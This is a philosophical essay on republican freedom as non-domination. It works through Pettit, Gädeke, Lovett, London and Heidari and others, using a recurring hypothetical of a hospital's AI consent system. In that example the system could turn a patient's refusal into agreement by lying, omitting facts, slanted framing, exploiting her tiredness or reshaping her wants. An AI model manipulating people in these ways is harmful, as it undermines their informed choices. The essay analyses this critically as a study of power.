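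Pettit's rule that the holder of a power must be aware of it applies to groups too. His example is again a café, this time full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer they despise only if each of them knows that the others would back him if he mocked the man or told him to leave. Suppose all of them would gladly join in, but each thinks he is the only one who feels that way. Pettit says they then have the material resources to interfere but not the power. They could soon come to dominate the customer, but they don't yet.

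According to Pettit, Kolodny has two objections to this. The first is that the customers' ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them, so it shouldn't satisfy a republican, who won't accept a master's kindness as a constraint either. The second is that the truth is likely to come out. Pettit calls the first objection irrelevant. He grants the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to begin.

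Pettit could have said more about the first, because his theory already treats kindness and incapacity differently. As Simpson notes, Pettit allows an internal obstacle to count if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. A kind master can interfere and chooses not to, whereas a man who doesn't know he has a weapon can't choose to use it. Ignorance is like a phobia in this respect, but it is a much weaker protection, because a phobia may take years to cure and a single overheard remark can end ignorance.

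The requirement also has an odd result for slavery, the case republicans care about most. Suppose a man living abroad inherits a slave, and the letter telling him hasn't yet arrived. By Pettit's rule, the heir doesn't dominate the slave until he opens the letter. Pettit can point to others who dominate the slave in the meantime, such as the overseer on the estate or officials who would return a runaway. But if there were no such people, Pettit would have to say that the slave had no master until the heir opened the letter, which seems wrong while the law still counts the slave as property.

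Whether the hospital has this power depends on what the people who run the system know, regardless of whether software can be aware of anything. If the hospital had bought the system to explain forms and did not know that it could turn a patient's no into a yes, it would have the means to steer the patient but not the power to do so. It would gain that power when someone running the system learned of this ability from the test results.

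### The general and his missiles

Some individuals actually hold enormous power over strangers. In a 2003 essay, the philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s "for old times' sake" and maintained them as a hobby. In this scenario, Gaus had never heard of the general, who never did anything to him. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that he was less free, or that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

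The distinction between possible-for and possible-that doesn't help here, because the general exists, has the missiles and knows it. The republicans Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon instead hold that domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another when deciding what to do, and Gaus had no such relationship with the general. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this requirement. A person can be under someone's power without knowing it, and if people learned about the general, they would at once have reason to adjust to him. Bryan sees needing to take account of a powerful person as a symptom of domination that some cases lack.

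Bryan therefore accepts that the general makes people less free, but limits which threats of this kind count. An agent would have to bring about the interference intentionally, so an earthquake doesn't qualify. The interference has to be able to damage a person's standing as a citizen. And the danger can't depend on the world being wildly different, with other laws of nature or a transformed human psychology, for example. The general meets all these conditions. For Bryan, the general's power shows that institutions have failed somewhere, because nobody tracked the weapons, enforced the treaties or built adequate defences.

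Bryan takes the same view of an economic example from Paul Sagar. OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing states, could raise its prices sharply, and Sagar thinks it implausible that this possibility alone makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan accepts that it reduces people's freedom and calls for global regulation of such powers. He admits that this limits citizens' control of the state, which republicans also require, because the more that rules against domination fix in advance, the less citizens can decide by voting.

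Bryan's answer is consistent, and anyone who accepts that the kindly master's slave is unfree has little ground for rejecting it. Readers who share Gaus's intuition can learn from it what to do about the general, but it gives them little new reason to think Gaus's freedom was at stake. It may help to notice how crude the general's power was. Unless he made himself known and issued demands, he could have killed Gaus but couldn't have kept him from taking one job while leaving him free to take another. The system had much less power over the patient, but that power applied to exactly the decision she was making.

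### The mugger in the park

A mugger who finds someone alone at night has complete power over her for a few minutes. Lovett and Pettit count this as domination, though of a contingent kind that exists only in that situation. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks they are wrong and that their mistake obscures what domination is.

Gädeke asks when a mugger in a park begins to dominate other people. If it is when he points his gun, domination is a kind of interference, and unused power plays no part in it. If carrying the gun is enough, he dominates everyone in the park, including a sunbather who never notices him. Pettit's awareness requirement narrows this to the people the mugger has noticed, since he can't decide to rob someone he hasn't seen. Gädeke doesn't think this settles the matter, because it leaves out what makes a slave's position different from that of a person in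 temporary danger.

Gädeke's own answer is that a power dominates only if social norms and practices sustain it. She compares a rapist in a society that treats men and women as equals with one in a society that regards a woman's refusal as part of a game. The first can attack a woman if nobody is near, but loses his power as soon as somebody turns up. The second keeps his power even if she calls the police, because the courts won't convict him. Gädeke calls the first power opportunistic and the second robust. Robust power depends on many people besides the attacker, including the neighbours, officers and judges who go along with it, so women in the second society suffer what she calls systemic domination even when no particular man has power over them. For the same reason, the inherited slave whose new master hasn't yet heard of him poses no problem for her account.

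Gädeke gives several reasons for not simply recognising two kinds of domination. No state can prevent every opportunistic crime, so if muggers dominate, a republic can at most make interference unlikely, which liberals offer too. A theory that counts every such power also can't explain why a white man robbing a Black woman in a racist society differs from the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sharper example, in which a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has the power to kill the slaveholder at that moment, but it would be strange to call him the dominating party.

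Lovett and Pettit have a good answer to the charge that they end up with the liberal view. The chance that someone will interfere is the product of two others:

chance of interference = chance that he wants to × chance that he succeeds if he wants to

Suppose a kind master wants to interfere on one occasion in a hundred and always succeeds. A would-be robber in a well-policed town wants to rob a given passer-by on one occasion in ten, but police and bystanders leave him only one chance in ten of succeeding. The risk of interference is 1% in both cases. Republican protection aims to lower the chance that someone who wants to interfere will succeed, however rarely anyone wants to. So a state that can't stop every mugger may still reduce domination, whereas finding people a kinder master only lowers the chance that he will want to interfere.

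But this doesn't answer Gädeke's point about the escaped slave. Neither does Pettit's remark in 2026 that someone who generally has little power may still dominate while an opportunity lasts. It seems best to say that the robber briefly has power over the slaveholder's choice, while the slaveholder's society denies the robber the status of a free person. Pettit himself distinguishes free choices from free persons, so he could accept this and keep his view of the mugger.

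The two accounts differ about the patient. For Pettit, a power that lasted only as long as the conversation could still dominate her. For Gädeke, the answer depends on what would have happened if a nurse had overheard the system trying to steer a reluctant patient. If the nurse would have stopped it and the hospital would have been held accountable, the power was opportunistic. If everyone would have regarded it as the normal way to get a form signed, the power was robust.

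### Too common to be a complaint

Even without coalitions, a very large number of people may count as having dominating power, which McCammon calls the problem of cheap domination. Matthew Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. Marilyn Friedman worries about carers, who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and about people with a gift for persuasion, though whether they dominate anyone depends on when persuasion counts as interference. Pettit himself has said that without a state to protect children, even loving parents would dominate them.

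Friedman proposes to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. The gentle giant then dominates no one, but neither does the kindly master, and M. Victoria Costa points out that a woman who escapes her husband's violence by constantly placating him would also count as undominated. Others look at what a person can do without being punished. A carer who would go to prison for harming a patient lacks this kind of power, though she is physically able to do harm. On this view, laws against violence in the home reduce domination without requiring anyone to stop caring for others.

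Andreas Schmidt gives the example of two equally matched gunslingers who could each shoot the other at any moment. He argues that they dominate each other, although neither is superior. Critics reply that the gunslingers depend on each other's will, but that domination also involves an inferior status, which neither has.

Whether domination can be reduced matters more than how common it is. Illness is common, but that is no reason to stop complaining about it. If step 5 of Simpson's argument were true, no arrangement could reduce domination, and that would undermine the complaint against it. In the other cases something can be done, since somebody can confiscate the general's missiles and inspect the care home. But if all these powers count as domination, the word no longer tells us how bad a situation is, so a republican has to say how much power there is, over what, and what protection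 people have against it.

Whether a power is under control and whether its use would be interference are further questions. Before they arise, an agent must actually hold the power, and on Pettit's account that requires the following:

- The agent exists now. It may be a person, an organised body such as a hospital, or a set of people who can already count on one another.
- It has the means now and would need only to decide. A hospital that could buy a persuasive system next year doesn't yet have power over this year's patients.
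- It knows that it has the means. If it is a loose group, its members know that the others would join in.
- If it decided to interfere, it would succeed without anyone else having to change their mind.

Gädeke would add that other people's norms and practices must sustain the power. In this case, that might mean that a patient's complaint about how the hospital had obtained her consent would have no effect.

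## When persuasion counts as interference

A hospital can meet all these conditions and still not dominate the patient. If its system could turn her no into a yes only by telling her something true and relevant, the hospital has the power to steer her choice but not to interfere with it, and on Pettit's account domination requires a power to interfere. So whether the hospital dominates her depends partly on how the system would have changed her mind.

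Suppose the patient had leaned towards refusing because she worried about her privacy. The system could have tried to change her mind in several ways, and Pettit's definition gives a clear answer about whether they count as interference for only some of them.

### Reasons, lies and omissions

The system might tell her that the researchers will see no names and that they are studying her own illness. If both statements are true and she changes her mind, she has the same options as before and understands them better. Pettit would not call that interference, even if the system gave her the reasons only because the hospital wanted her to agree. But a true statement can also be a threat. "Patients who refuse wait longer for their scans" is true if the hospital makes them wait, and Pettit counts a credible threat as interference.

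It is harder to say whether persistence counts as interference. Pettit says that one way to replace an option is to raise the probability of a penalty that matters to the person who takes it. If the system gives her a new reason each time she declines, refusing may take her an hour while agreeing takes a minute. He also allows that people may need no protection against trivial penalties, but he doesn't say how long a conversation can go on before the lost time stops being trivial.

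A lie about who will see the records is the plainest case of misrepresentation, though for Pettit an option is misrepresented only if the person is misled about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says that only idiots ride bicycles. This interferes with a listener's choice if he is credulous and easily cowed, but not if he is confident enough to ignore it. The definition fits less neatly when the lie is about something other than the option. The system might claim to have lost a friend to the patient's illness so that she warms to it. She would have no false belief about what sharing her records involves. Pettit could reply that the system has manipulated her understanding of the option, because refusing now seems like letting down someone who is grieving. But misrepresentation would then cover much more than getting the facts of a choice wrong.

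A selection of true statements can mislead someone as effectively as a lie. Suppose the system correctly tells her that no record has leaked in ten years but omits that an insurance company is paying for the study. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which models how AI systems can help or wrong people, counts this kind of filtering as deception. But every explanation leaves something out, and a form that included everything would be unreadable.

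Pettit's way of telling options apart gives a standard for when someone has misrepresented a choice. Two versions of an action are different options only if the difference matters to the person or conventionally counts as mattering. Writing to a newspaper by letter or by email is usually one option. But if a person cares who pays for a study, sharing her records with an insurer's study and sharing them with a charity's study are different options, so a system that lets her assume a charity is paying when an insurer is has misrepresented what she is choosing. It is less clear whether the system has misrepresented her choice if she has never thought about who pays for research and would care only if somebody raised it.

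### Wording, weak moments and offers

The system could also vary how it words a fact. It might say that 95 in 100 patients who shared their records had no complaint, or that 5 in 100 complained. Neither wording replaces the option or leaves her with a false belief. If the wording interferes with her choice, it must do so by manipulating how she perceives the option, and Pettit mentions manipulation without defining it. Every question needs some wording, so if any wording that affected people's answers were interference, nobody could ask a question without interfering. One possible test is whether she would go back to her original answer after hearing both versions. If she would, the steering worked only because she had heard just one of them, which makes it look much like an omission.

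A question that leaves out refusal is easier to judge. The system might ask whether she would like to share her records with one research group or with all of them. Pettit says that removing an option may involve "something like agenda-setting". She could still answer "neither", but if she doesn't realise this, the question has misled her about her options.

Exploiting a known bias is the hardest case for Pettit. Suppose the system has learned that this patient agrees to almost anything when she is tired, and so asks her at ten in the evening. It tells her everything that matters in even-handed words, and she understands it. Her options are intact and her beliefs are true, so if something is wrong, it is in how she decides. London and Heidari's model can describe this because it distinguishes a person's considered values, the well-informed goals that make up her idea of a good life, from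 the other preferences she sometimes acts on. They call it a breakdown in agency when those preferences diverge from her values in a momentous decision. They also treat "dark patterns", designs that lead people into choices that serve someone else, as a form of exploitation, even though such designs need not communicate anything false.

A republican can say that asking the tired patient at ten o'clock is interference or that it isn't, but both answers cause problems. If it isn't, a hospital that knew every patient's weak moments could get nearly any answer it wanted without dominating anyone, although its patients would depend on its goodwill much as people depend on Pettit's doorkeeper. If it is, a charity collector's winning smile may be interference too, and almost everyone has some power to interfere with almost everyone else. It seems best to call persuasion interference when it works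 mainly through the person's weakness, but no sharp line separates that from ordinary charm.

Pettit takes the phrase "an offer you can't refuse" literally, to mean a reward that comes with an option whether or not the person wants it. A £50 payment for sharing her records leaves a patient's old options alone if she may turn it down. But if the hospital puts the name of everyone who shares their records on a wall of thanks, she can no longer share hers privately, so the thanks work like a penalty. A poor patient who can't afford to turn down money can still say no to it, so on this account the offer seems to leave her as free as she was. Many readers will find that too permissive.

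It can also be unclear whether something is a reward or a penalty. If everyone used to get the lower price, a £50 discount on scans for patients who share their records is in effect a £50 charge for refusing. Kolodny thinks that, unless it invades someone's body or property, interference means leaving her with a worse choice than she is entitled to. Pettit remarks that this is not very different from his own view. But Kolodny's view makes interference depend on a moral or legal judgement about what patients are entitled to, and Pettit wants to keep such judgements out of his definition of freedom.

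The system might also change what she wants. Over months of appointments, it might encourage her to think of herself as someone who gives to science, until sharing her records is what she would most like to do. All her options would still be open, and she would understand them correctly. Pettit's definition concerns a person's options and her understanding of them, so it doesn't clearly cover this case. Berlin's contented prisoner doesn't settle it either, because his cell is locked, while the patient can still press "no". But republicans objected to the doorkeeper because a person's choice depended on his will, and it is hard to think of a deeper dependence than having someone else settle what you want. Parents, teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better, and Pettit's definition gives no rule for distinguishing their influence from the system's.

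### The gifted talker

Marilyn Friedman thinks the republican account overstates how much persuasive people dominate others. Some people are naturally persuasive enough to talk the gullible out of their savings. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, they dominate gullible people even if they would never cheat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the state's main task is to minimise domination, it would seem to have a reason to restrain persuasive people, which is an unsavoury idea.

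Pettit's definition partly answers this, because whether the talker has a power to interfere depends on how he would get the savings. If he could get them only by explaining honestly why his charity deserves them, he has no such power. If he would have to lie, he does, but so does a clumsy liar with a trusting neighbour. This limits what Friedman's example shows about eloquence, but it makes her general worry more serious, because nearly everyone knows somebody who would believe their lies.

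If only actual or attempted interference counts, as Friedman proposes, the talker dominates nobody until he tries to cheat someone, and the hospital never dominated the willing patient. This seems right about the talker, since few people would call a trusting aunt unfree because her nephew could swindle her. But the proposal also implies that the kindly master doesn't dominate his slave, so a republican needs some other reason to treat an unused gift for talking differently from an unused whip. One possible reason is that the slave knows about the whip and adjusts to it, while the aunt doesn't adjust to her nephew's gift. Pettit can't rely on this, because he holds that people can be dominated without knowing it.

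McCammon looks for the difference in the kind of power each person has. In his doctoral dissertation, *Re[Public]an Reasons* (2015), he argues that domination requires "impositional" power, the power to make refusing worse for someone than cooperating, across a wide range of things they might be asked to do. A slaveholder has this power because his slave will obey almost any order if disobeying would be worse. The talker lacks it because he has nothing to threaten his victim with if she sees through him, and his skill at selling investments may not help him get her to move house. McCammon adds that impositional power is domination to the extent that its holder uses it in "deliberative isolation", guided only by his own sense of what is best.

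By this standard, the system doesn't dominate the patient, because it attaches no cost to refusing and tries to get only one thing from her. But the Encyclopedia also describes impositional power more loosely, as power that warrants confidence that one agent's will can simply replace another's. It compares this with Scott Anderson's account of coercion, in which the coercer's power is suited to stopping a person from pursuing her aims "regardless of her motives or reasons". Ordinary persuaders fail too often to fit that description, but one who nearly always succeeded, on nearly any subject, could fit it without threatening anybody.

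The test of what a person can do without sanction treats a talker who would go to prison for fraud like the carer who would go to prison for harming a patient. The Encyclopedia associates this test with Christian List and Laura Valentini and with Costa's work on domestic violence. Unlike Friedman's solution, it still allows that an unused power can dominate. It also removes the worry about the state, which can punish fraud without hindering eloquence. It works less well for framing and for exploiting a bias. Lying to someone to get her savings is a crime almost everywhere, but choosing flattering words or a moment when she is tired usually isn't, and a person won over in this way seldom knows that she has anything to report. A republican who relies on sanctions still has to decide which kinds of persuasion deserve them, and so which kinds are interference.

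### A definition that leaves the means open

London and Heidari define domination without listing the means. In their model, *i* is a person and *j* is another party. An outcome *b* is a description of what *i* does and how she lives, and *v* stands for her considered values, which rate each outcome against her various goals without reducing the ratings to one score. Party *j* dominates *i* if *j* has enough power over her information, her circumstances or anything else that affects her choice to make the following true:

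If *j* wants *i* to choose *b*, then *i* chooses *b*, regardless of how *b* relates to *v*.

In the patient's case, *j* is the hospital and *b* is sharing her records. "Regardless" means that the hospital's wish stays the same while her values vary. If her values favour sharing, the system explains the matter accurately, and if they favour refusing, it steers her. She says yes in both cases, so the condition is met. Her values in fact favoured sharing, so the system only had to explain, but the condition depends on what would happen in both cases and can therefore hold even if the power to steer her is never used.

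London and Heidari don't seem to have had such a case in mind. They write that a dominated person acts as she does because it is best by someone else's goals rather than her own, and that the dominating party uses its powers to shape her conduct. The patient acted on her own values, and nobody used such a power on her. They also hold that, except in insignificant choices, domination breaches at least one of their two conditions for a permissible interaction. One forbids leaving someone with no way to live above a basic minimum, and the other forbids taking away the lives she rates highest without leaving her something at least as good. An unused power does neither. By their formula, the hospital dominates the patient in a choice that matters, yet breaches neither condition.

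The formula handles some cases better than Pettit's definition. Good reasons usually persuade someone by connecting with what she cares about, whereas slanting the wording or asking her when she is tired can work whatever she cares about. We can separate these cases more cleanly by asking whether she would have given the same answer whatever her values were than by asking whether anyone misrepresented an option. But the formula is strict, because read literally it requires the steering to work every time.

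### What a success rate shows about one patient

Suppose the hospital tries its system on two groups of 100 patients who are alike in every relevant way. Neutral wording gets 70 yeses, and the best steering gets 85. If steering puts nobody off, it changes 15 of the 30 answers that would have been no, so it works on half of the reluctant patients. The 15-point difference between the groups understates this effect because it averages in the 70 patients who would have said yes anyway. Steering might also put off some patients who would have agreed, in which case it must win over more than 15 of the reluctant ones to reach 85.

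| Reluctant patients who switch to yes | Willing patients put off | Yeses if the system steers everyone | Yeses if it steers only the reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 85 | 85 |
| 25 of 30 | 10 of 70 | 85 | 95 |
| 30 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 85 | 100 |

The last column applies to the patient, because her system would have steered her only if she had leaned towards no. A system that steers only people who lean towards no can have much more power over them than its average effect suggests. Many experiments on AI persuasion report average effects, but we can't tell from those alone which row is correct.

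A success rate of one half can describe two different powers. Each of the thirty reluctant patients may have an even chance of giving way, so that the hospital has an unreliable power over all of them. Or fifteen may always give way and the other fifteen never, so that it has complete power over some patients and none over the rest. London and Heidari's condition could hold for the fifteen who always give way, but it would hold for nobody if each patient had an even chance. The hospital may know only the totals. It would then know that it can get more signatures, but not whose, and it is debatable whether that satisfies Pettit's rule that the holder of a power must be aware of it.

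The willing patient is one of the seventy, and no trial can show how steering would have affected her reluctance, because she had none. The system might easily have overcome a refusal based on a passing worry, but it might have failed to change one based on a firm principle, whatever it tried. So the claim that it could have changed her mind if she had refused is partly a claim about what kind of refusal hers would have been.

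These figures also measure the power to steer, which is different from the power to interfere. If the hospital's most effective way to steer is a lie that 90 of the 100 patients would believe, it has the power to misrepresent the option to 90 people, even though the lie would add only 15 yeses. If a clearer explanation is most effective, the hospital can get the same 15 extra yeses without interfering with anyone.

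### Power that people accept

The hospital may need none of these means if its patients already believe that a good patient says yes. Michael Thompson thinks that power is deepest when people accept it. He calls this constitutive domination: a community's norms, institutions and values shape how people reason, so that they regard power relations and collective goals as legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that neo-republicans have been misled by their examples of slavery and despotism, which rested on the threat of violence, and so overlook ideologies that make violence less necessary. Thompson's example is the transfer of public goods to private elites, which many people accept as natural or as the result of free exchange even when it leaves them worse off. He also objects to calling such power "arbitrary", because the people under it don't see it that way.

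On this view, the patient's agreement might be suspect even if the system had no power to steer her, because a lifetime of deferring to doctors had already settled her answer. Neo-republicans reply that only agents dominate, though they can do so through norms and ideologies. This is a good reply if the hospital encourages deference in order to get signatures, because she then depends on the hospital's will. If deference to doctors simply grew up over generations, it is hard to say whose will she depends on, and republicans would have to explain what is wrong, if anything, without appealing to domination.

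London and Heidari's definition would miss this kind of power too, because they treat a person's values as fixed. Someone whose values had been shaped to favour sharing would simply be choosing what she valued. Thompson has the opposite problem, since everybody's values come from somewhere. If a patient refuses because her family taught her to distrust hospitals, her upbringing has shaped her choice as much as a trusting patient's has shaped hers. Thompson could ask who gains from the belief that good patients share their records, but the patient may gain too if the research leads to a treatment for her illness.

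## What it takes for a power to be controlled

Suppose the hospital did have a power to interfere, because its system could have lied to the patient if she had leaned towards refusing. For a republican, the hospital dominated her only if that power was uncontrolled, since some interference does no harm to freedom. Simpson retells an example of Pettit's in which a man who wants to drink less gives a neighbour the key to his drinks cabinet, and she promises not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. If he asks tonight and she refuses, she takes away one of his options, but on terms he set. If she refused because he had annoyed her, or because she had decided that drink was bad for him, she would dominate him, even though he would lose the same option.

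The drinker controls his neighbour's power by pre-authorisation, because he decided in advance when she may use it. Governments, employers and hospitals seldom have such exact instructions from the people they affect, and republican theorists disagree about what else could make their power harmless.

Two imaginary governments illustrate the disagreement. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett imagines a group that holds most of the power in a society and uses it over everyone else as it likes, for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The rulers agree, since the rules will favour them anyway. In the second government, a wise ruler answers to nobody and always does what is best for his subjects.

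### Four accounts of control

Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, restates the account from his 1997 book *Republicanism*. On this account, interference is harmless to the extent that something forces the interfering party to track the "avowable" interests of the person interfered with, meaning those she is ready to avow, whether or not she ought to. An official who serves people's interests by luck, or because he feels like it, is not controlled, because nothing forces him to serve them. A government has to track the interests that its citizens share, while a private party has to track those of the particular person. So the hospital could not defend lying to a reluctant patient by pointing out that patients in general want medical research to succeed.

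Pettit intends this as a test of fact. Christopher McMahon had argued that people can reasonably disagree about what their shared interests require, so whatever a proper procedure decided would count as non-arbitrary, and republicans could never object to it. Pettit answers that McMahon has the order reversed. A proper procedure is likely to approve a tax because citizens already control how the government taxes them, and its approval doesn't create that control.

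Pettit admits a different difficulty with societies whose religion puts wives under their husbands. The wives may not be ready to avow any interest in ending the arrangement. He says that the husbands dominate them, but the state has no authority to intervene.

Samuel Arnold and John Harris would avoid this result. In *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), they argue that Pettit's early account was better than his later one, and they understand the early account in terms of what is actually good for all citizens as citizens. A law ending the husbands' authority could then be in the wives' interests whatever the wives said about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett objects that this would reduce a worry about domination to a worry about the common good. The objection seems answerable, since we could know what the common good is and still have to ask what makes the powerful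 serve it. A harder problem is that people disagree about the common good, and those who reject the official version will feel that somebody else's will governs them.

Lovett's procedural account leaves interests out. It holds that power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everybody knows about. Pettit's later account, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), depends crucially on who constrains the power. He also began to say "uncontrolled" instead of "arbitrary". On this account, a power is harmless if those subject to it control it, meaning they have enough influence to give it a direction. Citizens should have equal shares of control over the state, since anyone with a larger share would dominate the others.

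| Account | A power is harmless if | Rulers who obey their own rules | Wise ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit, 1997 | Something forces it to track what people avow | They dominate | He dominates |
| *What is arbitrary power?* | Something forces it to track what is good for people | They dominate | He dominates, unless more than his wisdom keeps him to it |
| Lovett | Public rules reliably bind it | They largely stop dominating | He dominates, unless such rules bind him |
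| Pettit, since 2012 | Those subject to it control it in equal shares | They dominate | He dominates |

### Rulers who obey their own rules

Lovett accepts that his account largely clears the ruling group of domination. The Encyclopedia quotes his earlier view that even racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have ceased to be systems of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. They would still have been oppressive for other reasons.

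Arnold and Harris test Lovett's view on a rule to expel minority students. If a school announced the rule publicly and applied it without exception, Lovett would have to say that the rule dominates nobody. He could add that it is unjust in some other way, since non-domination is only one value among several. They reply that most republicans put non-domination at the core of justice, so they would be praising a rule highly by saying that it eliminates domination. This reply works well against Pettit, who thinks that non-domination alone can guide a just state, but less well against a republican who thinks that justice also requires equality for its own sake.

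The weaker groups in Lovett's story had reason to ask for written rules, and McCammon's account helps explain what they gained. Suppose a man may harass his neighbour as he pleases, and a new law then allows him to put the neighbour in the stocks but never to whip him. The law is vile, but the man no longer decides alone what to do to his neighbour. In Lovett's society, a subordinate who knows the rules can plan her day around them, and any single ruler who exceeds them will face a judge.

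But the rulers still write the rules. As the Encyclopedia points out, a law can reduce what each member of a powerful group may do on his own while strengthening the group as a whole. If the rulers can meet tomorrow and add a new privilege, everyone else is at their mercy, much as a slave is at the mercy of even a master whose habits are regular.

Lovett's verdict is more convincing if nobody can change the rules. If the society's founders died long ago, their code has no procedure for amendment, and the judges enforce it against everyone, the code might still be cruel. But republicans who hold that only agents dominate would struggle to say whose will the victims now depend on, and "oppression" seems a better word for what they suffer. In a 2022 book, Lovett makes the more modest claim that any public constraint on a person's or group's ability to frustrate other people's choices may reduce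 domination. Even someone who thinks the ruling group still dominates can accept this.

### Why the wise ruler's wisdom isn't enough

On all four accounts, a wise ruler dominates his subjects if only his wisdom restrains him. Pettit's reason, which Simpson quotes from the 2012 book, is that a moral commitment does not remove the power to interfere. A person who thinks interfering is wrong may still come to prefer it, out of weakness or malice. Only external checks can contain his domination, by removing the option of interfering, replacing it with one that is worse for him, or putting it "cognitively off the menu". Pettit thinks one person can interfere with another in similar ways, so checking a power means interfering with its holder.

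Arnold and Harris doubt that Pettit's own examples meet this standard. The neighbour returns the key on time because she values the friendship, and a government listens to its citizens because it fears a revolt. If the neighbour stopped caring about the drinker, or the government decided its citizens were too timid to rebel, the control would disappear.

*Domination and enforcement* presses a similar objection against the state. Pettit thinks that people in a stateless society would dominate one another even if they were all well motivated and respected one another's interests, since each could still interfere with the others. To improve on this society, a state would have to give people control that held whether or not the powerful cooperated, and the paper argues that no state can. A court can stop a minister, for example, only if officials and police officers carry out its orders, and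 they could refuse. The paper concludes that the case for the state rests on human failings, as James Madison thought when he wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary.

The objection is right that every check depends on somebody's will, but checks differ in whose will they depend on and in how much the power's holder could change before the check failed. The drinker's friendship is a weak check, because a neighbour who turned against him would no longer mind losing it. The threat of prison is stronger, because spiteful people don't want to go to prison either. A republican can drop the demand for unconditional control and ask instead for checks that would still work if the wise ruler became a bad one.

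Arnold and Harris also deny that people under a power must control it themselves. They consider why someone might stay in her own country rather than move to Sweden. At home she has a say in the laws, while in Sweden she would seem to rely on the goodwill of politicians who don't answer to her. They reply that if Swedish law effectively protects her interests, it also forbids officials to interfere with her arbitrarily, so she doesn't need anyone's goodwill. This is persuasive about officials, who have to follow the law, but less so about legislators, who can change it. If Swedish voters keep the legislators in check, she depends on those voters continuing to want laws that also suit her.

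Goodwill still matters, even though it is insufficient. The political theorist Melvin Rogers, whose work the Encyclopedia describes, studies nineteenth-century Black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart. They wanted freedom from the arbitrary power of white Americans and a change in how white Americans regarded them. Rogers argues that legal checks were necessary but couldn't by themselves repair a system built on denying Black people's worth. Pettit similarly concedes that people can dominate one another through gossip, bullying or mockery in ways that no law can usefully contain.

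### Phobias, habits and settled character

Pettit requires external checks on a power, with one exception for internal restraints that make its holder unable to use it, such as a phobia. A kind master who turned cruel would use the whip, but a master with a phobia of whips couldn't use one however cruel he became.

The phobia removes the master's power rather than bringing it under anyone's control, so the exception fits the rest of Pettit's theory. The exception is narrow, because a master who can't touch a whip can still have his overseer use one.

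Suppose a master has left his slave alone for thirty years out of habit. If his arm would drop whenever he tried to strike, the habit is a disability and counts as a control on his power. If he could strike at any time, just as a driver who always takes the same road home could turn off at any junction, the habit doesn't count, however regular it is. The hard case is a master who could strike if he wanted to but can't bring himself to want to, because his habit might resemble either kindness or a phobia.

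Pettit's remarks support both views of whether this master still has the power to interfere. He would succeed if he wanted to interfere, which suggests that he does. But interfering is also not an option for him, in the sense that he never considers it, and Pettit mentions this as something an external check can achieve. It would be odd if making an option unthinkable removed it when the law did so, but not when the master's upbringing did.

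Simpson's village raises the same problem. He says that villagers who have given up caste could abandon their new convictions as easily as a kind master could abandon her kindness. That is plausible a year after the change, but less plausible of their grandchildren, who have never thought that a neighbour's touch could pollute a well. If deep character counts as a disability, the grandchildren no longer have the power to attack the man at the well. But then a master whose kindness was deep enough would not dominate her slave, and republicans would lose their favourite example.

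A better test might be what it would take to undo the restraint. If the holder could get the option back by deciding to, or by ceasing to make an effort, he is only restraining himself. If he would need years of treatment or somebody else's help, he lacks the option for now, whatever the cause. By this test some very settled traits remove options, and the republican has to accept that a few masters, considered apart from the law that backs them, lack the power to do certain cruel things.

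In practice this would seldom help the slave. We would expect thirty years of restraint from a master who can't interfere, and also from one who can but hasn't yet felt like it. The slave can't tell which kind he has, so he has good reason to stay careful. The same doubt arises about any agent whose restraint comes from training, including an AI system.

### How much control is enough

No check stops every attempt to interfere, so Lovett and Pettit care about how likely someone who wants to interfere is to succeed. Invented figures for a ruler who may or may not stay wise illustrate this.

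| What restrains the ruler | Risk of interference if he stays wise | If he turns selfish | If he turns cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| His conscience alone | 1% | 60% | 95% |
| Concern for his reputation | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Courts whose orders the police obey | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the ruler has a 98% chance of staying wise and a 1% chance of each kind of corruption. His subjects' overall risk is then about 2.5% with conscience alone and 1.1% with the courts, a reduction that may not seem worth much trouble. A republican compares the columns separately and sees that, if the ruler turns cruel, the courts reduce the risk from 95% to 10%. Control therefore comes in degrees, and a check can add a lot of it while changing the overall risk only a little.

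Pettit uses the eyeball test to set how much protection people need against one another. They need enough that nobody has good reason to fear or defer to others. This level of protection is well short of perfect safety. Some free persons will suffer more crime than others, and Pettit thinks even convicted prisoners can keep their status as free persons if the same system of protection covers them.

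He judges what counts as a good reason by local standards, which is a weakness if a society has long taught people to expect little. Lovett and Pettit specify the most demanding local standards, but that helps only if someone in the society already demands more.

A state needs a different test, because no citizen can look a government in the eye as an equal. Pettit separates the laws that bind citizens from the laws that settle who makes those laws and how. Any law will disappoint someone, but the arrangements for making laws pass the "tough-luck test" if the people who lose have reason to think they were unlucky, rather than subject to a hostile or indifferent will. Suppose a new road takes part of a farmer's field. If the planners had to consider her interests as seriously as anyone's, she may be sorry about the road but have no grounds for resentment.

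Pettit thinks a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it equally. He describes three forms of control. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, entrenched rights and a requirement to justify decisions by considerations that all sides regard as relevant. Contestatory control lets citizens challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and through public protest. Selectional control is the power to choose who governs, by election or by appointment under public scrutiny.

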